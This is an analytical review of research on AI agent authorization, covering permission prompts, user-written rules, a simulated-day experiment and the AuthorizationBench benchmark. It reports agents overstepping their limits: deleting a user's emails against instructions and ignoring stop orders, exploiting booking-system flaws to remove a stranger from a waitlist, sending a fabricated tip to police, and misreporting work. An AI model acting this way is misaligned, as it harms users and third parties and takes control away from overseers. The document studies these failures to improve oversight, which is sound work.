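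Still, there are good reasons to think people examine plans more closely than permission prompts. A plan concerns decisions they expect to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to work out who made the main decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore usually concern the part of the work people have handed over.

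Many users may be unable to judge what they are approving. A lawyer who has Claude Code build a tool to find missing clauses in contracts can tell whether a plan covers the right clauses, but may have no idea what a shell command does. Even an expert can't always tell from the command alone, since "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a review of 290 incident reports about agents and files, found 31 that involved prompts showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they don't show how common the problem is.

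An approval prompt may also leave out the information that would make a request look wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the individual invoices.

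Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw the details of the action, the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps. The second group typically took 39 seconds to decide instead of 16, and turned down slightly more harmless requests. With only 20 people in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the 55% approval rate, because the volunteers were there specifically to judge requests. A plan has an advantage here because it shows the steps together, soon after the user has stated the goal.

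Timing probably helps as well. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction is still easy, and there may be only one to review, while prompts interrupt them in the middle of other things. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that checking prompts cancelled out the time the agent saved, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." The 17 experienced developers interviewed in 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) put effort into planning with their agents so that they would have less to review and repair later. Most rarely watched the agent while it worked. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) similarly said of planning, "A lot of problems were solved before any code was written."

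An approved plan is better evidence of what a user authorized than an approved command, but mostly for the approach the plan describes. A plan to move customer records to a new database may omit that the agent will delete the old one first. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers reviewing finished work relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Developers who do this would miss any step the agent added. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally also turns on auto mode, so the user may not see the later steps.

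Nobody appears to have tested whether people pay attention to plans, as Anthropic did with permission prompts. An experimenter could take a sensible plan, add one step that contradicts the user's request, and count how many people object. For comparison, another group could see the same step in a permission prompt. Without such a test, we can't rule out that people skim plans too and find more in them to disagree with.

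### What an agent can infer from a yes

The tester experiment allows a rough estimate of how little an approval reveals about intent. Suppose one command in ten is unacceptable, meaning the user would refuse it if they understood it. Suppose also that the user approves 97% of acceptable commands, the overall approval rate in Claude Code, and 86.4% of unacceptable ones, as the testers did. An approval then lowers the chance that the command was unacceptable only from 10% to 9%, while a rejection raises it to about a third.

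The inputs to this estimate come from different groups of people, and users with their own files at stake would probably catch more unacceptable commands than the testers did. But even if they caught half of them, an approval would lower the chance that a command was unacceptable only to about 5%. An agent that learned its user's wishes by counting approvals would mostly learn how the user responds to permission prompts.

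Salerno and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their interviews. Some people approved requests because they were tired or had a deadline, and the researchers argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself be taken to mean that someone wants the same decision in future. Anthropic saw the same mistake in its automated reviewer, which sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one.

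People who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. New Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users supervising differently, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, and 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched their agent's output and intervened when necessary. But an interruption may come too late to prevent damage, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents work.

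An agent can also learn more about what its user wants from interruptions than from approvals. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 5% were to change the requirements partway through. Clicking "allow" looks the same whether or not the user has read the command, but a user who stops the agent to type "leave the old database alone" has stated a limit they hadn't mentioned before.

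## Rules written in advance: an experiment with 113 people

A user could also set a limit like that as a standing rule before the agent starts, instead of having to catch the agent mid-task. Products now get permission in three main ways: they ask the user about each action, have another AI model review actions on the user's behalf, or apply rules the user set beforehand.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for giving users a say in what their agents may do, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Many of the proposals try to save users effort. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or other context instead of asking for them. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

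The commercial agents mostly relied on frequent prompts or a reviewing model that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking.

The Claude chatbot let users mark each kind of action "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking, and when questioned, it claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The inference is reasonable, since they had asked for an email, but they had also chosen a setting that required their approval. The agent resolved these conflicting instructions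 without telling them.

### A simulated day

Yan compared all three approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). Yan preregistered the experiment, recording the planned analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Yan classed the other seven as overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the participant's bank transactions.

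One group had to allow or deny all 18 actions. In the model-review group, eight actions went ahead without a prompt because a Claude model had judged them acceptable before the study. The model passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.

The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. Participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

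| | Approval of each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with model review. The second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for several comparisons.

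The AI reviewer could only allow an action or pass it on to a person, so people made every refusal, and the model-review figure doesn't measure how well an AI reviewer blocks overreach. People in this group saw the same seven overreach requests as the first group, with eight fewer harmless ones in between. Despite having fewer interruptions, they blocked slightly less overreach, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

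The rules group was also formed differently from the others. Yan at first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was too small. Nineteen of its 35 members were recruited later, so they may have differed from everyone else in some unnoticed way. But these later recruits don't explain the result. Without them, the gap between own rules and approval of each action was 25 points, although that figure depends on only 16 people with rules.

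Writing rules did not reliably save time either. It took about half a minute, and most of the reduction in prompts came from the five actions that no rule covered. The rules removed only about two prompts per person. Yan expects the savings to add up over many days, since people would write their rules only once. That would hold for rules that settle a question, but an "Ask me first" rule produces a new prompt every time.

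Afterwards, participants rated how much they felt in control, how hard the process was, and three similar statements. None of the ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. Each person had used only one design, so couldn't compare it with another, and the groups may have been too small to show moderate differences. But people in the rules group reported a high degree of control even though more unrequested actions went through, so a developer can't treat users' feeling of control as evidence that a permission system is keeping the agent within its task.

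### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 people in the rules group each wrote four rules. Of these 140 rules, 114 were "Ask me first", 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". Sixteen people chose "Ask me first" in every category.

Together, this group faced 245 overreach actions. Their "ask" rules turned 199 of these into prompts, of which participants approved 133 and refused 66. Another 15 ran automatically, so 148 went ahead. "Never" rules blocked the other 31.

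The rules group did worse than the group that approved each action because it approved more of the overreach requests it saw, 67% compared with 40%. Its many "ask" rules explain why it did no better, but not why it did worse, since the other group received prompts about every action. If the rules group had approved requests at the 40% rate, about 80 would have gone through instead of 133, and it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the other group.

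Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved requests more often, because the groups saw different prompts. Someone who had ruled out access to private data never received a request to read their messages, so the people who received it were probably more permissive. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, since the 39.6% blocking rate counts everyone in the group, including those whose rules blocked the action automatically.

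People may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, so any prompt they still saw was probably fine. An experimenter could test this by letting some people choose "Ask me first" and giving others the same setting by default. Both groups would see identical prompts, so if the people who chose the setting approved more often, making the choice would have to be the cause.

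### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Before the simulated day, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, two for each category. One of the spending questions was about a small fee needed to finish something the participant had requested, and the other was about an optional extra they had not requested. The answer choices were the same as for the rules.

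In the rules group, people gave different answers to the two questions in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. Neither of the other options would have fitted both examples. A person who chose "Never" for spending would have lost the ride to the airport, while one who chose "Do it automatically" would have paid for the lounge pass as well.

More surprisingly, when someone answered "Never" twice or "Do it automatically" twice, they chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases and "Ask me first" in ten. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. People may have been firm about the two examples but able to imagine a third that they would answer differently. If so, they were right to be cautious, since a rule has to cover cases its author hasn't thought of.

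Participants showed the same caution in their rules about private information. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "Never" would have blocked nothing that their goals required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked and only ten chose "Never". They couldn't know in advance what would come up, and outside the experiment an agent can't sort out an inbox without reading private mail. Across all the categories, "Never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 that the participant's goals required, all of them in the other categories.

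Mazurek, Arsenault and colleagues (2010), in *Access control for home data sharing*, also found that people's ideal rules for sharing data at home were complex and that setting rules in advance was often insufficient. Among the programmers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. "Ask" was far more common in Yan's experiment, which may be because participants had at most 18 requests to deal with, while the programmers were describing tools they use regularly. People who have answered prompts for a month might be more willing to commit to a rule.

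Even a firm rule works only if the software correctly identifies the actions it covers. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to sort other programs' functions into categories such as "delete" and "send", based on their names and descriptions. In a test on 120 functions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the functions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment with 113 people used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect its results.

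### Were the seven actions really overreach?

Participants did not treat all seven actions alike. The table shows how often people approved each one when they received a prompt about it:

| Action | Approval of each action | Model review | Own rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 98 of 109 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 53 of 109 |
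| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 48 of 101 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 45 of 101 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 47 of 109 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 45 of 107 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% | 35 of 109 |

Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the day's stated goals. This test is strict, because a good assistant does many things that nobody spelled out. Participants wanted to get to the airport for a flight, and confirming the flight could easily be part of that. Many of the 98 people who approved the call may have thought they had already clearly implied their permission. Others may have considered it unnecessary but harmless.

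Yan worked alone, and the paper doesn't mention anyone else checking which actions counted as overreach. People outside the study could easily read the day's goals and say which of the 18 actions the assistant had been asked to take. If most of these people included the call, it should not count as overreach.

The label fits the other six actions better, since more than half of the people asked about each one refused it. The disputed call doesn't explain why the rules group approved more. Without it, approval rates were 32% for people asked to approve each action, 40% for people with model review and 61% for people with their own rules.

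A more basic difficulty is that approving an action authorizes it. An assistant that suggests travel insurance and buys it after the user agrees has not overstepped, even if nobody had mentioned insurance before. Most of the "overreach" that went ahead in this experiment was therefore authorized by the time it happened. Even the 15 automatic actions followed a rule the participant had written, although someone who lets an assistant spend money automatically may be thinking only of purchases they have requested. So the blocking rate measures how often people turned down extras, and it measures protection only if they didn't want those extras.

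### What a yes meant

The participants' earlier answers give some evidence of whether they had wanted these actions all along. The eight opening questions covered something similar to each overreach action except the call to the airport. The rules group saw 168 prompts about those six actions. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests (43%) where they had earlier answered "Never", and 78 of the other 112 (70%). Their earlier preferences clearly had some influence, but they often approved a request despite having answered "Never" to a similar question.

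The wording may explain some of these reversals. The opening question about private messages specified that the participant "didn't ask it to touch" them, whereas the later prompt described the action only as reading their private messages. A participant who had forgotten what they requested could have assumed it was part of the job. Showing the original instructions in the prompt might have helped, as it seemed to in Hossain and colleagues' study.

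Some participants may have said yes because refusing felt awkward. People comply with intrusive requests far more often than they expect to. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns had an experimenter ask 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room. All but three complied. Most students who only imagined the request said they would refuse. In a second experiment, telling people they could say no did not significantly reduce compliance.

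Sommers and Bohns attribute this to the social pressure of the encounter, which should be much weaker when the request comes from software and "Deny" is as easy to click as "Allow". Yan's participants refused half of the overreach requests they saw, and they were nearly three times as likely to approve the call to the airport as the public post. Compliance may have influenced some decisions, but it can't explain that pattern.

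For most of the approvals, the most likely explanation is that people decided when they saw the request. Someone who chooses "Ask me first" has said they will decide then. Their yes authorizes the action but is weak evidence that they wanted it beforehand.

The participants might also have answered differently in real life. The $25 lounge pass cost them nothing in the simulation, and the messages and bank transactions were not their own. People might well protect their own messages more carefully, but a traveler with a long wait might want the lounge pass more than someone imagining a flight.

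At the end of the session, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The paper does not report their answers. These answers could help separate the explanations, because someone who approved an action and marked it as unwanted a few minutes later had probably misread the prompt or felt pushed into agreeing.

Yan suggests that people might commit to more rules if the rules were narrower, for example by applying only to a particular recipient. Rules could also separate what the user requested from what the agent came up with on its own, as the opening questions did. A person could then allow spending on anything they had asked for and forbid spending on extras. The agent, or a model reviewing its actions, would have to tell the two apart. In this experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions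 to the participant, along with three that the goals required. But a rule forbidding everything outside the request, as Yan defined it, would also have stopped the call to the airport.

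## When agents overstep in everyday use: a deleted inbox, a gym booking and 4,367 complaints

People who connect an agent to their real accounts can be harmed by what it does, unlike the participants in Yan's simulated day. In February 2026, an agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails after she had told it to wait. Yue knew far more about the risk than most users because she is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.

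### A deleted inbox

Yue first tried OpenClaw on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her larger main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told the agent to check this inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

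The agent started deleting mail anyway. Yue ordered it to stop in messages she later posted as screenshots (Krebs on Security, 2026), but it carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to her Mac mini, the desktop computer running the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb." The agent then told her she was right to be upset and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

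LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction". A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent no longer has it. This would explain why an agent that had behaved well for weeks suddenly stopped waiting. A small test inbox may never have triggered compaction, in which case testing there would not have revealed the problem.

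Yue could reasonably expect the agent to wait, because she asked for suggestions and told it not to act in the same message. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Emily asks for almost the same thing but doesn't tell her agent to hold off. Yue's case is the clearer overreach because she stated the limit. She could also expect the agent to stop when she told it to. Some of the newcomers who tried Operator and Manus were afraid to interrupt, but Yue did interrupt and the agent didn't stop.

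Her trust in the test runs was less well founded, because an agent can forget an instruction after reading a lot more mail. It was a natural mistake, since people reasonably assume that a human assistant who waits for approval on twenty emails will also wait on two thousand.

Her instruction was also only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete her mail. If the software itself had blocked deletions until Yue clicked a button, her mail would have been safe even if the agent lost her instruction.

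### A place in the gym class

In August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI agent to book him into gym classes. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was using OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude. He delegated the booking because it was, he told the ABC, "a chore."

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* follows the ABC's account closely. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on a waitlist, and the agent used another flaw to remove the person in first place. It told Andrew that it had done this as a test and that he was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have contacted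 them.

Accounts differ on whether Andrew asked to move up the waitlist before or after the agent removed the stranger. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up. In The Next Web's version, it had already done so when Andrew asked whether it could move him to the top. The security researcher Florian Roth defended the agent by arguing that Andrew had asked for first place when the system offered no legitimate way to get it. That defense fails if the agent acted before Andrew asked.

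Even if Andrew asked first, his question is a weak justification for removing someone else from the list. A gym receptionist asked the same question would probably say no or offer to call if a place came up. Hardly anyone would take it as an instruction to remove a stranger from the list. Andrew could reasonably expect the agent to do what a member can do on the booking page, but with less effort for him. He hadn't ruled out removing other people because most users wouldn't imagine that an agent might do so.

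This unstated limit protects someone other than the principal, unlike a user's wish that an agent not reply to their landlord. Even if Andrew had explicitly approved the removal, the agent would have wronged the stranger, because the place was not Andrew's to give away. An agent therefore can't find every limit by predicting what its principal would accept.

Andrew's wishes about the early bookings are less clear. They broke the gym's rules too, but The Next Web mentions a request to undo only the removal. He may have been pleased to have classes reserved months ahead, or he may not have thought about how the agent had done it.

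ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, responded with a notice that describes the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve". The notice relates it to specification gaming, in which an AI system technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what they do. Limiting the agent to such tasks would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class looks low-risk. Reviewing its actions might have helped if the approval request had mentioned the stranger.

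The Next Web also reports a remedy from Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar. Barlow now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. This instruction covers both things Andrew's agent did and is short enough that people might use it, but Yue's agent ignored an even shorter one.

Andrew later asked the agent to email the software provider about the flaw. It sent him a draft for approval, and he replied, "Yeah, send it." The agent had not asked for approval before removing a stranger from a waitlist. It may have treated email as needing approval without recognizing that a cancellation affects another person at least as much.

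The details are somewhat uncertain. The main evidence that the stranger lost their place is the agent's own message, and agents sometimes misreport what they have done. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond.

### A list of prohibitions with a gap

Professionals who write limits for an agent can also leave gaps. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that some Claude models had exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on data, and that another had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

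Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the incident. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a Philadelphia police form to send a made-up tip from someone who might have seen a person "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

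The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and not passed on for investigation. They still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The model evidently didn't count a false murder tip as "destructive", though one could argue that it is and that the instructions therefore covered it. The other four prohibitions concern accounts, personal data and money. The list was a sensible guess at what could go wrong on a random website. Yan's participants faced the same difficulty when they wrote rules for a day they couldn't foresee, and most of them chose to be asked instead, which isn't possible in an automated test because nobody is there to answer.

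This happened in a test, not in everyday use, and a test that sends a model to random pages is bound to produce odd situations. Anthropic also describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. It nevertheless turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Removing a permission in this way works even for actions that nobody has thought to prohibit.

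### Sorting the complaints

Incidents that make the news are unusual almost by definition. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, contained 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope and by what it did to avoid detection. These strict criteria leave out ordinary annoyances and honest misreadings of instructions.

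Mittal and colleagues started from what users objected to, regardless of how the agent had interpreted the task. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A post counted if it described a problem with how an agent had handled a task it was given, such as doing more than the user requested or falsely reporting that something was finished. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent simply couldn't solve a problem.

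The researchers first found 120 suitable posts by hand and grouped the failures in them. They then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six categories and brought the total to 23. Finally, a model sorted the whole collection. It found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 separate failures in them. The table gives nine of the categories as shares of those 6,623:

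| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 2.5% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
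| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Mittal and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of two human readers on 95 posts. About 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only about two thirds of the failures the readers had found. It probably missed a larger share in the full collection, because most of the 95 posts were ones it had already flagged. The categories also overlap. Yue's agent falls into three of them because it ignored an instruction, took a consequential step without asking, and acted when it was supposed to advise.

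These posts are good evidence of what some users expect. In the researchers' paraphrase, one user compares GitHub's coding agent with a human co-developer, who "would pause and ask." This user expected the software to follow the norms of working with colleagues, but may not have told it so. Another user complained, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else," which supports treating an approved plan as a limit on what the agent does next, at least for this user. A developer could turn such posts into a list of situations to test, including some that designers might not have thought of.

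The percentages are much less useful. The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the collection, but this isn't a failure rate, because the other posts weren't reports of successful tasks, and many weren't about a particular task. Calculating a rate would require a count of the occasions on which an agent could have overstepped, which the Reddit data doesn't include. Mittal and colleagues say they used the posts to identify kinds of failure and did not try to estimate how common each one is.

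There were 276 complaints about agents failing to ask and 81 about agents asking too much. This is the comparison most likely to mislead a developer, who might conclude from these counts alone that agents should ask more often. People post about deleted folders, but hardly anybody posts about an unnecessary question that takes a few seconds to answer. The ratio could be the same even if needless questions were many times more common than missing ones.

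For similar reasons, the large share of complaints about ignored instructions does not show that agents break stated limits more often than unstated ones. Someone whose agent ignored a written instruction can quote it and expect sympathy, while someone in Andrew's position has to argue that the agent should have known better, and may be told they should have written a better prompt.

Over the 18 months, complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% of failures to 21%, while the shares for wasted time and resources and for stopping too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people now give them bigger tasks. That is plausible, but a share can also fall because other complaints have increased.

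### What 73 users had experienced

Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 people who often used agents to get a better idea of how common the failures are. Nearly half were software engineers and about a third were researchers. Participants first described a time when an agent had let them down. They then read short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, covering five of the 23 categories, and said whether something similar had happened to them.

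Only 36 of the 73 people recalled a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and their stories covered 14 categories. After people read the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. For instance, nobody had mentioned an agent that flattered them or apologized too much, but 13 of the 16 people asked about this had experienced it.

The number of people who had experienced a type of failure had no measurable relationship to how often people recalled it (a correlation of -0.06, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03). With only 23 categories, and 14 to 17 people judging each, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship, but there should have been some sign of a close one.

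The scenarios don't fully solve the problem, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the more serious types were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was -0.61). Bypassing a security control and exposing information were rated most serious, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5, while needless asking scored 1.9.

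These are opinions about how noticeable a failure would be, not measurements of how often people miss one. The link may partly reflect sensible reasoning, since a hidden failure has longer to do damage. But if the participants are roughly right, complaints will underrepresent the failures that matter most. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information reported experiencing it, though it may have happened to others without their knowing. Andrew knew about the stranger on the waitlist because the agent told him. If it had moved him up without saying why, he might have thought he was lucky.

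People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it did, and were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risk, in which people give more weight to dangers they have read about than to ones they have lived through. Another possible explanation, which is less reassuring, is that the study recruited frequent users of agents, so anyone who had given up after a disaster was unlikely to be in it.

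Participants who had experienced a failure tended to say they would reword their instructions or check the work themselves, while those who had only imagined it were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. One programmer whose agent had strayed beyond the task discarded its changes, redid the work, and from then on spelled out the scope and reviewed every change before accepting it. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic, and rewording an instruction is certainly easier than giving up a useful permission. But wording failed to protect Yue, and a clearer prompt won't help if the agent has lost the instruction rather than misunderstood it.

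The posts and scenarios don't show what satisfied users had assumed. Siegler welcomed an agent's unrequested list of messages still awaiting a reply, but another person might have complained that the list was outside the task. A collection of complaints would include only the second reaction, and a developer who relied on it would conclude that agents should never make such lists. To learn how many people hold an expectation, researchers would have to ask everyone whose agent did the same thing, including those who liked it and those who hadn't noticed. To measure how often agents overstep, they would need separate tests that define beforehand what the agent is authorized to do and also count the runs that went well.

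## AuthorizationBench: how often agents stay within what was asked

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that agents carry out in a simulated environment, to measure how often agents overstep. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. That figure is a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but comparing different kinds of runs shows when these agents were more likely to overstep.

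### The authorization contract

Zhang and colleagues define each task with an "authorization contract", which consists of the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would count as overreach. The agent receives the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions, so it has to work out the limits itself.

In one task, a principal's program won't compile. The principal authorizes the agent to diagnose the error and consult a forum, but not to post from the principal's account. In the run the paper describes, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have recorded a success, even though the agent had exceeded its authorization.

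The researchers deliberately made it technically possible for agents to overstep, so the simulated forum accepted the post. They also checked that an agent could finish each task without overstepping.

### From 44 cases to 6,864 runs

Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases of agents going beyond an instruction, drawn from social media posts, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They used language models to turn each case into a contract and then into a working task, with checks at every stage.

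The researchers created another 242 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time. They either moved the task to a different area of life, changed whether overreach would cause direct harm, or replaced the pressure that might lead an agent to overstep. One such pressure is an approved procedure that takes many steps when an unauthorized shortcut is available. Another is an old instruction that still seems to apply although circumstances have changed.

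AuthorizationBench tested four models on all 286 tasks, each model at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the record of each run and judged completion and overreach separately. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on overreach in 97.

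### When agents overstepped

The lowest rate was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. However, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

Agents overstepped their authorization about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%). In one task, the principal asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

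The main comparisons are as follows:

| Runs | Overreach | Compared with | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overreach would cause direct harm | 17.9% | It would not | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions | 17.6% | Ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% | It did not | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, but individual models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Developers can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model better at respecting limits.

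To test whether potential harm made agents more careful, AuthorizationBench used 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overreach would cause a direct safety or privacy harm. Overall, the difference in agents' behavior was small enough to be due to chance, although a modest real difference remains possible. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was reliably more careful when overreach would cause harm.

The malicious instructions came from text planted in the agent's environment, such as a forged policy. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped less often when they met this kind of text than under an ordinary pressure. This may be because developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, whereas a shortcut around a tedious procedure can look like efficient work. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A skilled attacker might write more effective text than the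 planted text in these tasks.

The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, that figure would have been about 47%. Overreach therefore seems to be concentrated in particular combinations, so developers can look for the situations that cause it.

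### Does asking first help?

In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before finishing, and these runs had less overreach than the others. This held for every model at both levels of effort and in all three harnesses. Adjusted for model, harness, effort and area of life, the odds of overreach were an estimated 40% lower when the agent consulted the user.

But the agents chose when to ask, so this association doesn't prove that asking helps. The adjustment did not account for differences between individual tasks. Agents may be more likely to ask when an instruction is vague than when a forged policy seems to settle the matter. If they are also less likely to overstep on the tasks that prompt questions, the gap could appear even if the answers made no difference. The same agent may also be more cautious in some runs than in others, which would lead it to ask more and overstep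 less.

Many of the questions came too late to prevent the first unauthorized action. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both overreach and a question, the agent first asked a question only after it had overstepped. Counting only questions asked in time wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because an agent that oversteps at its first step has had no chance to ask.

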